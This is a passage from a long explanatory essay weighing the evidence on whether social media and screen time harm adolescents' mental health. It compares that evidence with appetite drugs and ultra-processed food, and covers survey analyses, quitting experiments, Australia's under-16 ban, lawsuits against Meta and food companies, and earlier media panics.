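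The trials are harder to reconcile with the idea that people who drink or eat too much just lack willpower. Researchers assigned semaglutide at random, so both groups should have had about the same willpower at the start. The participants in the 2025 trial weren't seeking treatment, yet those on the drug had fewer drinks when they drank.

The drugs also count against the claim that engineered food is irresistible. Someone who starts semaglutide buys fewer cookies, even though the cookies haven't changed. Cornell researchers found that American households cut their grocery spending by about 5% and their savory snack spending by about 10% within six months of a member starting a GLP-1 drug. The appeal of these foods evidently depends on the eater's appetite as well as the recipe.

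But a food can be very hard to resist without being irresistible. Varenicline helps people stop smoking, and nobody takes that as evidence that cigarettes aren't addictive. Within a year of stopping the drug, participants in the large semaglutide trial regained about two-thirds of the weight they had lost. The food around them may have contributed, but weight loss also increases hunger, whatever kind of food is available.

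## How large are the measured effects of screen time?

Most evidence about screens and mental health comes from surveys, in which teenagers estimate how long they spend online and report how they feel. In the trials of ultra-processed food, by contrast, researchers could assign people to a diet and weigh them two weeks later. On average, teenagers who spend more time on social media are somewhat unhappier, but researchers disagree about how large the difference is and whether social media causes it.

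### Specification curves

Researchers who analyze such a survey must decide which questions measure well-being, which measure screen use, and which other differences between teenagers to adjust for. With three reasonable measures of well-being, two of screen use and a choice of whether to adjust, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible analyses. A researcher who reports only one may have picked it, perhaps without realizing, because it gave the expected answer.

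In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski tried to avoid this problem with a specification curve analysis, which covers all the reasonable analyses instead of one. Orben, in *Improving Transparency*, describes four steps:

1. The researchers list every defensible way to analyze the data.
2. They run these analyses and rank the results from most negative to most positive. The ranked results form the curve, and the middle one (the median) serves as a summary.
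3. They create artificial data in which screen use and well-being are unrelated, by subtracting the estimated effect of screen use from each teenager's well-being score. They then rerun everything on 500 random samples of these data, to see how often chance alone produces a median as large as the real one.
4. They repeat the analysis with other things in place of screen use, such as sleep or bullying, for comparison.

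Orben and Przybylski used two American surveys and one British one, covering 355,358 adolescents in total. The British survey alone allowed about 604 million analyses, because researchers could combine its 49 questions about well-being in different ways. Orben and Przybylski ran 20,004 of these analyses.

In the median analysis, a teenager whose screen use was one standard deviation (SD) above average scored 0.035 SD lower on well-being in one American survey, 0.005 SD lower in the other, and 0.032 SD lower in the British one. None of the artificial samples gave a median as large, so the association is very unlikely to be due to chance. But screen use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, and Orben and Przybylski concluded that this was too little to justify a change in policy.

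The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so 0.4% means a correlation of √0.004, or about 0.06. If half of teenagers were heavy users and half were light users, the gap between the groups in SDs would be

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation. This gives about 0.13 SD, or 2 points on a well-being scale with an SD of 15. About 45% of the heavy users would still score above the average light user.

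The study became famous for comparing screen use with other factors associated with low well-being. Compared with the association for screen use, the association for eating potatoes was 0.86 times as strong in one American survey, and the one for wearing glasses was 1.45 times as strong in the British survey.

These comparisons are a poor guide to harm. In the British survey, binge drinking had almost exactly the same association with low well-being as screen use, yet binge drinking is not considered safe for 14-year-olds. In the second American survey, listening to music had an association 33 times as strong as screen use did. Few people think music makes teenagers unhappy, and unhappy teenagers may listen to more of it.

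### How the choices change the number

The median depends on which analyses go into it. These are some of the results from the British survey:

| Analyses included | Median association with well-being (SD) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.032 |
| Electronic games only | +0.013 |
| Owning a computer only | −0.003 |
| Television only | −0.043 |
| Social media only | −0.056 |
| Parents rate well-being | About 0 |
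| Teenagers rate well-being | −0.046 |
| With adjustment for other differences | −0.005 |
| Without adjustment | −0.068 |

The psychologist Jean Twenge objects that "screen time" is too broad. In *But aren't the links between social media use and depression small*, she points out that it included watching television and merely owning a computer, which obscured the results for social media. The table supports this. Social media use explained about 0.9% of the variation in the British survey, which is still small, but it means the well-known 0.4% is not an upper limit for every kind of screen use.

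Twenge also objects that eight of the 11 well-being scales came from parents. This seems to describe a supplementary analysis limited to established questionnaires. In the main British analysis, parents' answers supplied 834 of the 1,667 measures of well-being, or half, which is still enough to pull the median toward zero. Twenge thinks parents don't realize how much their children are suffering. Orben suggests that parents' and teenagers' results differ for another reason: two answers from the same person tend to agree. A teenager in a gloomy mood may report both more unhappiness and more time online.

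In 2022 Twenge, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues reran the specification curves, as Haidt describes in *Social Media is a Major Cause of the Mental Illness Epidemic* (After Babel, 2023). Using Orben and Przybylski's analytical choices, they also found correlations below 0.05. When they looked only at girls and social media, the correlation rose to about 0.20. A correlation of that size explains 4% of the variation, ten times Orben and Przybylski's 0.4%, and corresponds to a gap of about 0.41 standard deviations between two groups of equal size.

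Their re-analysis also left out some of the adjustments, because adjusting for a consequence of screen use can hide its harm. *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012* makes the same objection to several earlier studies. Suppose a girl's phone keeps her up at night, the tiredness makes her dislike school, and disliking school makes her unhappy. Her dislike of school is a mediating variable, a step between the phone and the unhappiness. The British analysis adjusted for attitudes to school, which would remove this part of the phone's effect.

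But if she disliked school first, and that made her both unhappy and more likely to use her phone, the adjustment is correct. Sewall and Parry (2024), in *Social media and youth mental health*, use simulations to show how ignoring such common causes biases conclusions. Adjustment cut the British association by more than 90%, so the estimate depends heavily on which variables really are common causes. A survey that questions teenagers only once can't settle which ones are.

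The two sides are now fairly close on the size of the correlation. According to After Babel, a 2020 review by Orben put the correlation between social media use and low well-being at 0.10 to 0.15. Haidt and Rausch (2026) report in *Social media is harming adolescents* that a 2022 meta-analysis by Jeff Hancock and colleagues found almost no association with overall well-being, but correlations of 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety. Most of the remaining disagreement is about what causes the association and whether it is large enough to matter.

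### Why "0.4% of the variation" can mislead

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teenagers, 60 of the 500 heavy phone users are depressed, compared with 40 of the 500 light users. Heavy users are 50% more likely to be depressed, yet phone use explains only about 0.4% of the variation in who is depressed. This is because most heavy users are not depressed and some light users are, so phone use is a poor predictor of depression. If phone use caused the whole difference, it would still account for 20 of the 100 cases.

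The percentage also depends on how much people's use varies. If every teenager spent exactly five hours a day on social media, time spent would explain none of the variation in their well-being, however harmful it was. And an average for all teenagers can conceal a larger effect on some of them.

Twenge notes that the correlation between childhood lead exposure and adult IQ is only −0.11. This shows that a small correlation can reflect serious harm. But researchers have plenty of other evidence that lead damages the brain, and they need comparable evidence about social media.

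### Errors in measuring screen time

People are bad at estimating their own screen time. In 2021 Douglas Parry and colleagues pooled studies that compared people's estimates with logs from their devices and found a correlation of only 0.38. If the errors are random, they make any real association look weaker. A true correlation of 0.15 between logged time and low well-being would then show up in a survey as about 0.15 × 0.38, or 0.06, which is the size of Orben and Przybylski's result.

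The errors may not be random, though. If unhappy teenagers overestimate their screen time more than happy ones do, surveys will exaggerate the association. Logged screen time would reduce this bias, but it can't show whether the heavy use or the unhappiness came first.

Another alternative is the time diary, in which teenagers record what they did during the day. *Improving Measurement*, by Orben, describes analyses that paid particular attention to screen use before bedtime. Orben and Przybylski concluded from the diaries that screen time had no meaningful link with well-being. Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020) replied in *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being* that in the main set of diaries, heavy users of social media were twice as likely to be depressed as light users. They also objected that Orben and Przybylski had looked only for a straight-line relationship. In many surveys,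 teenagers who use screens for about an hour a day are slightly happier than those who don't use them at all, and well-being falls only with heavier use, so a straight line understates the decline.

Even with better records, total screen time would still combine very different activities. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* cites correlations with happiness that range from −0.01 for reading news online to −0.11 for general internet use. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a momentary assessment study of digital technology use* (2025), the Oxford researcher Jun Zhao says that what children do on screens matters more than how long they spend on them.

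The effect of screen time also depends on what adolescents would otherwise be doing. *When screen time helps, hurts, and has no effect on adolescent well-being* reports on 2,539 British adolescents. Screen time was associated with lower well-being when it replaced sleep or exercise, but with higher well-being when it replaced passive time. A girl who gives up an hour of Instagram may benefit more if she sleeps instead than if she does nothing.

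The clearest harm from screen time may be to sleep. In *Adolescents’ screen time displaces multiple sleep pathways and elevates depressive symptoms*, screen time predicted several sleep problems three months later, with standardized effects of 0.14 to 0.30. The effects on depressive symptoms were much smaller, at 0.03 for boys and 0.05 for girls.

### Which comes first

Studies that survey the same teenagers repeatedly can show whether heavy use comes before or after unhappiness. *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction* compared teenagers with themselves over several years. When boys used social media more than usual, they were later less satisfied on only two measures, by 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations. When girls did, they were later slightly less satisfied with most parts of their lives.

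The psychologist Candice Odgers argues that where researchers do find associations over time, those associations suggest that teenagers with mental health problems use social media more or differently. In After Babel's *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, Haidt and Rausch accept that unhappiness sometimes leads to heavier use, but they say most of the recent, high-quality studies find that heavier use predicts later depression. *Massive analysis of longitudinal data links social media* (Dolan, 2026) describes a large review that also found that children who used more digital media, particularly social media, tended to fare worse.

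That is evidence against the idea that unhappiness explains the whole association, but it is weaker evidence that social media causes depression. A girl whose friends drop her in March may spend April online and be depressed by June. Her heavy use came before the depression, but losing her friends may have caused both.

### Experiments on quitting

Random assignment deals with this problem, because losing friends doesn't affect which group a person is assigned to. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They later worked with Meta on a much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election, in which some Facebook and Instagram users stayed off for six weeks and the comparison group stayed off for only the first week.

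| Evidence | Participants | Length | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 1,661 | 4 weeks | 0.09 SD in well-being |
| Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | 6 weeks | 0.06 SD in emotional state |
| Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 | 6 weeks | 0.04 SD in emotional state |
| Ferguson's meta-analysis | 27 studies | Varied | 0.09 SD, not significant |
| Meta-analysis cited by Haidt and Rausch | 5,544 in 32 trials | Varied | 0.19 SD in depression, 0.28 in anxiety, 0.22 in well-being |

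The experiments by Allcott and colleagues are good evidence that leaving one platform makes adults feel slightly better on average. They may understate the benefit of leaving social media altogether, since participants could spend the time they saved on other apps.

The psychologist Christopher Ferguson published the first widely discussed meta-analysis in 2024 and concluded that such studies undermine the claim that cutting back would improve teenagers' mental health. But his margin of error, −0.02 to 0.20 SD, includes both zero and the 0.19 SD effect that the other meta-analysis found for depression, so his result doesn't rule out the benefit that critics think exists.

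Haidt and Rausch object that Ferguson combined very different experiments, including some that did not reduce social media use. They cite a re-analysis of the same data in which breaks of less than a week made people feel worse by 0.175 SD and breaks of more than a week made them feel better by 0.156 SD. They attribute the early dip to something like withdrawal. This is plausible, but the re-analysis split the experiments by length after Ferguson had published the results, so the pattern could be due to chance. A better test would randomly assign people to breaks of different lengths.

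The 32 trials in the more favorable meta-analysis averaged only about 170 participants each. Their average effect is at least twice as large as those in the experiments by Allcott and colleagues. One reason may be that small trials are less likely to be published if they find no effect. The difference may also arise because many small trials recruited students or heavy users and asked them to cut back on several platforms at once.

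Some newer results look more impressive. In one trial, 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25 either limited social media to an hour a day for three weeks or used it as usual. Those who cut back had significantly less depression and anxiety and slept better. The trial is more useful as evidence about distressed young people than about the average teenager.

In a 2025 study of 373 Americans aged 18 to 24, 295 chose to try a week's break from social media. Their depression fell by 0.37 standard deviations and their anxiety by 0.44. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the break rather than from wanting a change or expecting to feel better.

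Another 2025 experiment blocked mobile internet on people's phones for two weeks, and 91% of participants improved in at least one of attention, mental health and well-being. About 88% would do so by chance if each measure were equally likely to go up or down, independently of the others. The comparison with people whose phones still had internet access, which also favored the block, is much better evidence.

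Expectations can distort results even in randomized trials, because participants know whether they have quit. In a 2020 experiment by Meta, people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to internal documents cited by Haidt and Rausch, Meta dismissed the findings as "tainted" by the "existing media narrative". The company had an obvious interest in dismissing them, but the objection is reasonable. People who have heard for years that social media is bad for them may expect to feel better without it, and these studies lack an objective check on participants' reports like the blood test in the semaglutide trial.

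### One person quitting and everyone quitting

Haidt argues that these experiments miss much of the harm, because social media also affects teenagers who don't use it. Suppose a 13-year-old girl quits Instagram alone. She gains 2 points of well-being because she no longer compares herself with other girls there, but loses 3 because her friends still use it to make all their plans, so she is 1 point worse off. If all her friends quit with her, they can make plans some other way, and she may be 2 points better off. An experiment that takes her off Instagram for a week while her friends stay on would make Instagram look good for her.

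A week is also too short for teenagers to make new friends or take up a sport. Experiments on individuals therefore can't show what would happen if a whole class or town gave up social media for years. The effect could be larger, as Haidt expects, or smaller, since an isolated teenager whose only friends are online might lose more than anyone else gained.

There is some evidence that students feel trapped on social media. In a study that Haidt and Rausch cite, American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. But the average student was willing to pay to give up the apps if most other students on campus did too. This suggests that many students use these apps partly because everyone else does. The study doesn't show how much quitting would improve their mental health.

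Facebook's rollout to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006 comes closer to a test of a change in a whole group. Economists found that students' mental health worsened by about 0.09 SD after Facebook reached their college. This is strong evidence about early Facebook, which had no short videos and was very different from TikTok.

Studies in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States also found that mental health worsened after high-speed internet arrived. But faster internet brings games, shopping and pornography as well as social media. One study of its earlier spread in the United States found that well-being improved, probably because local economies improved too.

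In a cleaner test, researchers would randomly choose some schools, have all their pupils give up social media together, and compare them with other schools for at least a year.

### Australia's ban for under-16s

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required platforms including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. This seemed likely to provide a national test.

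In a study published in the *BMJ*, Courtney Barnes and colleagues at the University of Newcastle surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the law took effect and three months afterward. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, some through fake accounts or other people's, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use did not change among those aged 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16. If it would otherwise have risen among younger teenagers too, the law may have had slightly more effect than these changes indicate.

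The government's own evaluation found much the same. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports on 803 children aged 10 to 15:

| | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Thought most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |

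Children could easily keep their accounts. Half of those who still had one said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Sleep quality, self-esteem, distress and well-being had not changed.

The evaluation can't rule out that social media is harmful, because few children stopped using it. If giving it up improved every child's well-being by 0.2 SD, the 4.4-percentage-point fall in the share of children using restricted platforms would raise average well-being by only 0.044 × 0.2, or about 0.009 SD. With 803 children, the evaluation would probably have missed any change smaller than about 0.09 SD. A change that large would have required roughly 45% of the children to quit.

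An improvement would also have been hard to interpret, because the evaluation had no comparison group of children the law didn't cover. The first survey took place around the end of the Australian school year and the second during the next one, and this difference in timing alone could affect sleep and mood.

Stricter enforcement would make the test better, but not perfect. Geraghty and Goldstein (2026), in *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids*, note that a 14-year-old could still legally watch YouTube without an account. The evaluators plan to compare children who lost their accounts with those who kept them, but the groups may differ in other ways, such as how strict their parents are. The most promising early sign for Haidt's theory is that fewer children now think everyone their age is on social media. The evaluators scheduled a further survey for November and December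 2026 and another for a year later.

### What Ferguson, Odgers and Haidt now think

Ferguson is the most skeptical of the three. In November 2025, Ferguson said the effects in a new study of children were so small that screen use was "not associated with negative outcomes", but also noted that the sample was very small. A sample that small can easily miss a modest effect, so the study can't support such a firm conclusion.

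In a 2024 review of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, Odgers wrote that there is no evidence that social media is driving an epidemic of mental illness, but that the platforms need considerable reform. These views are consistent, since a platform can expose children to predators or violent videos even if it has little effect on average rates of depression.

Haidt and Rausch now separate the question of whether social media is safe for adolescents from whether it caused much of the rise in teenage mental illness in the 2010s. They say it is clearly unsafe, because of direct harms such as sexual extortion as well as depression and anxiety. They are more cautious about whether it caused much of the rise, which they call plausible and likely. The experiments, mostly on adults and young adults, support a small average effect on mood. They are much weaker evidence about what caused a decade-long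 trend among teenagers.

They also argue that the evidence doesn't have to be conclusive, because wrongly restricting social media would do little harm, since children would just have to wait until 16 to open an account. The harm may be greater than they suggest. In a survey they cite, 52% of American teenagers said that what they see on social media makes them feel more accepted or supported through tough times. Most Australian children said the new law had made no difference to them, but 20% said it had affected them badly and 12% said it had affected them well.

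## Small average effects and harm to heavy users

Suppose an app lowers well-being by one standard deviation (SD) in 5% of its users and has no effect on the rest. The average loss is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 SD, which most researchers would call trivial. But for the affected 5%, the loss is enough to move someone from the middle of the population to roughly the bottom sixth.

The same average could arise if every user lost 0.75 points, which nobody would notice, or if the app badly hurt some people and helped others:

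| Share harmed | Loss for each | Share helped | Gain for each | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 points | 0% | – | 0.75 points |
| 100% | 0.75 points | 0% | – | 0.75 points |
| 15% | 15 points | 10% | 15 points | 0.75 points |

Researchers could in principle distinguish these cases with a randomized experiment, because large losses for a few users would make well-being scores more spread out. But if a random 5% of users lost 15 points, the standard deviation among users would rise only from 15 to about 15.35. Detecting that reliably would require more than 10,000 people in each group, and researchers still wouldn't know who had lost the points. It is more practical to follow individuals and measure how each one's well-being changes with use.

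### Teenagers who kept diaries

Patti Valkenburg, Ine Beyens and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam have questioned the same teenagers many times to see how the effects of social media differ between them. In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) asked 63 people aged 14 and 15 how happy they felt, six times a day for a week. On average, the teenagers felt no better or worse after using social media passively, meaning they looked at posts and messages without replying. But 46% tended to feel better, 10% tended to feel worse, and 44% felt about the same.

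Those percentages are rough. Each teenager answered about 34 times, so chance alone could easily push someone past the researchers' cutoff, a correlation of 0.1. A statistical test found more variation between teenagers than chance would readily produce, but only for whether they had used social media passively, not for how long.

A larger study, *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (Van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025), had less encouraging results. In it, 479 Dutch adolescents reported every evening for 100 days. On days when they used social media more than usual, 64% tended to be less happy, 11% tended to be happier, and 24% showed little or no difference.

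The share of teenagers who seem worse off is more than six times as high as in the earlier study, but the methods differed. The later study used a cutoff of 0.05 instead of 0.1, so it counted weaker effects. Its questions also covered the whole day instead of the past hour, and it included TikTok, unlike the earlier study.

An extra hour and a half of social media typically went with a small drop in happiness, roughly 1 point out of 100. This looks more like slight harm to most teenagers than severe harm to a few. However, a diary study compares a person's days of heavier use with their days of lighter use, so it would miss harm to a girl who loses sleep to her phone every night, as well as harm that builds up over months.

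The results also differed by app. Teenagers felt worse on days when they spent more time on TikTok, YouTube or Instagram, but felt closer to their friends on days when they spent more time on Snapchat or WhatsApp.

The study can't show that the apps caused the teenagers' moods, because the teenagers reported their app use and mood at the same time. In *Especially TikTok, YouTube and Instagram harm young people's mental health* (van den Beukel, 2024), van der Wal suggests that YouTube may keep teenagers from seeing their friends, but also that teenagers may watch more videos on days when they can't see them.

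### Compulsive use and hours of use

A heavy user may be someone who spends many hours on an app or someone who can't stop. Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health*. They used data on 4,285 American children whom researchers had followed for four years from an average age of 10. From the second year on, the children answered questions about addictive use, such as whether they had lost control of their screen use. Xiao and colleagues grouped the children by how their scores changed over time.

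Nearly a third of the children had social media scores that started low and then rose. Their risk of suicidal behavior was 2.14 times that of children whose scores stayed low, and the risk for children with high scores was 2.39 times that of the same group. Total screen time at the start of the study was not associated with any of the outcomes. According to NewYork-Presbyterian's *JAMA Study Links Addictive Screen Use to Suicidal Behavior in Adolescents*, about 5% of all the children reported suicidal behavior at the fourth-year follow-up, so it was uncommon even among children with rising or high scores.

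The study supports the idea that losing control of screen use matters more than hours of use, but the comparison favors that conclusion. The researchers measured addictive use up to the year in which they measured suicidal behavior, whereas they measured screen time four years earlier, at an age when few children use much social media. A fairer test would compare addictive use at 13 with hours of use at 13.

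The direction of cause is also uncertain. Children from poorer households and those with unmarried parents were more likely to have high scores, and hardship at home could lead to both compulsive use and suicidal thoughts. One question was about using social media to forget problems, which unhappy children are more likely to do anyway. Weill Cornell Medicine's *Study Finds Addictive Screen Use, Not Total Screen Time, Linked to Youth Suicide Risk* says the study doesn't prove that addictive use causes mental health problems.

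### Teenagers who use no social media

In January 2026, Ben Singh and colleagues reported that among 100,991 Australian students in grades 4 to 12, those who never used social media were often not the happiest, as they should be if harm simply increased with use. The study grouped students by how much they used social media between 3 and 6 p.m. on school days. The heaviest users spent at least 12.5 of those 15 hours a week on it.

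In grades 7 to 9, the odds of low well-being were 3.13 times as high for girls with the heaviest social media use as for moderate users, and 2.25 times as high for boys, according to HealthDay's *Moderate social media use tied to the best well-being outcomes in teens* (2026). If 10% of the girls with moderate use had low well-being, an odds ratio of 3.13 would mean about 26% of the girls with the heaviest use did. But in grades 10 to 12, students who used no social media also had higher odds of low well-being than moderate users, 1.79 times as high for girls and 3.00 times as high for boys.

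In Adelaide University's *Social media sweet spot for Aussie teens*, Singh calls this "a real Goldilocks scenario" and suggests that helping teenagers find a middle ground may work better than a ban. The data don't establish this, because the students reported their use and well-being in the same survey and the researchers adjusted only for demographic differences. A 16-year-old boy with no friends has little reason to open Snapchat, and giving him an account wouldn't necessarily make him happier. Likewise, the heaviest users may have spent more time on social media because they had nobody to see after school.

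### Do unhappy teenagers use social media more?

Reverse causation, in which unhappiness leads to heavy use, can make a harmless product look dangerous. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 teenagers are unhappy, and that 40% of them become heavy users of an app, compared with 16% of the others. Of the 184 heavy users, 40 (22%) would be unhappy, compared with 60 (7%) of the 816 light users. Heavy users would be about three times as likely to be unhappy, even though the app had harmed nobody. Hartanto, Quek and colleagues (2021) argue in *Does Social Media Use Increase Depressive Symptoms?* that researchers should take this explanation seriously.

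Researchers can partly rule out the possibility that poor mental health leads to heavier social media use by comparing teenagers who were in similar mental health beforehand. Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, followed 1,195 young people in Melbourne with yearly surveys. They adjusted for each person's depression, anxiety, sleep, bullying and social media use in the previous year. After these adjustments, about 28 in 100 of those who used social media for more than two hours a day had high depressive symptoms a year later, compared with 22 in 100 of those who used it for less than an hour, a difference of 6.3 per 100. The difference was largest for girls aged 12 and 13, at 10.8 per 100, but that estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 2.7 to 18.9.

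This is better evidence of harm than a single survey, and it suggests that hours matter too. But it can't rule out causes that arose after the earlier survey, such as a family breakup. Other studies have had different results. Brown (2026) cites a British one that found no evidence that time spent on social media or gaming predicts later depression or anxiety.

Teenagers may also react differently to the same amount of use. In *A harsher reality for adolescents with depression on social media*, Janssen, Valkenburg and colleagues (2025) found that depressed adolescents scrolled no longer than others but felt more insecure. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use predicts increases in early adolescents' depressive symptoms* similarly reports that how strongly teenagers reacted to seeing people who seemed better off predicted their later symptoms.

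Reverse causation does not rule out harm from the product. People who drink because they are miserable can become more miserable by drinking. If an app has the same effect on unhappy teenagers, the harm will fall mostly on people who were already struggling, and an average over all users will understate the harm to them.

### How much revenue comes from the heaviest users

In some industries, heavy users supply much of the revenue. A House of Lords committee reported in 2020 that the British gambling industry made 60% of its profits from the 5% of customers who were problem gamblers or at risk of becoming so. In Australia, the government's Productivity Commission estimated in 2010 that problem gamblers accounted for about 40% of spending on gaming machines.

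Alcohol revenue is somewhat less concentrated among heavy users. Aveek Bhattacharya and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the 4% of people in England who drank at harmful levels provided 23% of sales revenue. Everyone who drank more than the official guideline, including that 4%, provided 68%. If all of them had cut down to the guideline, revenue would have fallen by about 38%.

Some video games sell "loot boxes", which contain random prizes. James Close and colleagues found in 2021 that the top 5% of buyers generated about half of the revenue. Heavy spending alone isn't a sign of addiction, since some gamers are rich and a few keen readers buy a large share of all books, but the team found that spending was correlated with gambling problems rather than with high earnings.

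Given these figures, sellers have a reason to neglect their most troubled customers, or even exploit them. A casino would lose much of its income if it helped its problem gamblers stop, and might gain little by making the evening more pleasant for occasional visitors. Harm can result even if no manager intends it, because a company that tests new features and keeps those that raise revenue will tend to keep the ones that get its biggest spenders to spend more.

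The incentive is probably weaker for social media and food, because time and appetite limit how much one person can consume, whereas one gambler can lose a thousand times as much as another. Suppose 5% of an app's users spend six hours a day on it and the rest spend one. The heavy users supply about 24% of the viewing time, and roughly the same share of advertising revenue if advertisers pay equally for everyone's time. A company could afford to lose some of that revenue, but it would still have a reason to encourage moderate users to spend more time on the app, since they supply the other 76%.

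### The prevention paradox

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out in the 1980s that many people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. Suppose an app has 100 heavy users and 900 other users, and it causes depression in 5% of the heavy users and 1% of the others. A heavy user's risk is five times as high, but the app causes 5 cases among heavy users and 9 among the others.

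Treating only the heavy users would miss most of the cases. A small change for everyone might prevent more, but 99% of moderate users would gain nothing from it, because the app would not have made them depressed. Rose called this the prevention paradox: a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person in it.

The argument works only if moderate use does some harm. In the Melbourne study, nearly all the extra risk of high depressive symptoms was among people who used social media for more than two hours a day. They had 6.3 more cases per 100 than the lightest users and 5.6 more than people who used it for one to two hours. For poor well-being, though, even people who used it for one to two hours had 3.3 more cases per 100 than those who used it for less than an hour. The paradox may therefore apply to poor well-being but not to high depressive symptoms.

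Researchers disagree about how much gambling harm falls on low-risk gamblers. Matthew Browne and colleagues estimated in 2016 that this group suffered about half of all gambling harm in the Australian state of Victoria, because there were so many of them. Paul Delfabbro and Daniel King objected that this method counts minor regrets, such as having less money for other entertainment, as harm. Whether harm is mostly concentrated or widespread can depend on how serious a consequence must be before researchers count it.

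### Individual causation in court

Someone who sues for an injury has to show that a product harmed them in particular, which population studies can't do. Suppose an exposure multiplies a person's risk by R. As a rough guide, the share of exposed cases that would not have happened without it is

(R − 1) / R

In the Melbourne study, R was 1.29 for high depressive symptoms. Even if the whole association is causal, social media would account for only about 22% of cases among heavy users, and nobody could use the study to identify which ones. On the same assumption, the R of 2.14 for rising addictive use and suicidal behavior gives a share of 53%. A civil plaintiff usually has to show that causation is more likely than not, so a case that relied on statistics alone would need a risk that had at least doubled.

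Kaley, who won $6 million from Meta and Google in Los Angeles, could also offer evidence about her own life. The jury had to find that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, not that it was the only cause. Half of the award was meant as punishment, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social media addiction* (2026). Meta appealed in July after the judge upheld the verdict, and it maintains that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

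No second jury has yet ruled on the claim in the Los Angeles state court. Two teenagers, who had started using YouTube as early as age 3, blamed social media for their depression and eating disorders. Meta settled with one of them days before the trial and with the other on October 30, during jury selection, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Snap, the last defendant, settled with both on November 2, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). In August, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to nearly every US state and territory and to change how its apps work for teenagers. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay a further $25 billion, but that case concerned privacy and hate speech.

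Settlements are poor evidence of harm because a company may pay to avoid a risky trial or bad publicity even if it expects to win. They also prevent a jury from hearing evidence that might have helped either side.

Bryce Martinez, who developed type 2 diabetes and fatty liver disease by 16, brought the first personal injury suit over ultra-processed food, against 11 food companies. A federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed it in August 2025 because Martinez hadn't said which products he had eaten or how they had made him ill. Martinez then named 179 products and how often he ate them, but the judge rejected this version too in June 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Attempt to Amend in the First UPF Personal Injury Suit Fails* (2026), a law firm's advice to food companies, explains that Martinez could show that such foods raised his risk, but not that he would have stayed healthy without any one product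 or any one company's products.

That test is hard to meet for a disease with many small causes. If 11 companies each supplied a similar part of an unhealthy diet, removing any one of them might have made no difference, even though removing all 11 might have prevented the illness. Martinez asked the court to hold them responsible as a group. The judge refused, partly because the companies' products contained different ingredients. Seven similar suits were pending in July, some about far fewer brands.

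San Francisco's suit against food manufacturers alleges deceptive marketing and a public nuisance, so the city may only have to show that the products can cause disease in general, not that they made a particular resident ill. Population studies are much better suited to answering the general question. The court had not set a schedule for the companies' challenges by July, so it is too early to tell whether the approach will work.

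A verdict is a judgment about one person on the evidence the lawyers presented, and in a California civil case only nine of the 12 jurors have to agree. It can't establish how often an app harms its users. Martinez's defeat is even less informative about the science, because the judge ruled on whether his complaint was adequate before any trial. Documents and testimony from a trial can still be useful to researchers, particularly when they show what a company knew.

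The experimental evidence that ultra-processed diets affect weight is stronger than the evidence that social media affects mood, so one would not have predicted these outcomes from the experiments alone. Kaley won partly because she could blame two apps she had used for years, whereas Martinez had to divide the blame among 179 foods.

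## Do past alarms about new media show that this one is false?

People who doubt that social media harms teenagers often point out that earlier generations had similar fears about radio, comic books and video games. Most of those fears now look exaggerated, so perhaps today's will too. *Avoiding Irrelevance*, a preprint about technophobia in psychology, makes the stronger claim that early concerns about new technologies have repeatedly been inflated and then turned out to be wrong.

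Skeptics often call the present concern a moral panic. The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the term in 1972 with a study of mods and rockers, two British youth groups. By his definition, people in a moral panic come to see a person, group, event or thing as a threat to society's values. The mass media portray the threat in a stylized, stereotyped way, and editors, religious leaders, politicians and experts speak out and propose solutions. Eventually the concern fades, though it may return.

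Cohen's definition of a moral panic describes how people react, and they can react this way to a real danger. Even if the talk about Instagram fits his pattern perfectly, Instagram could still be harmful.

### Radio, comic books and violent video games

Americans owned about 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in movies. Preston wrote that many consumed them "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". Children who consumed more were more nervous, slept and ate worse, and had poorer health. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, Orben (2020) remarks that many parents today would be glad to find their children listening to a radio drama instead of playing with a phone.

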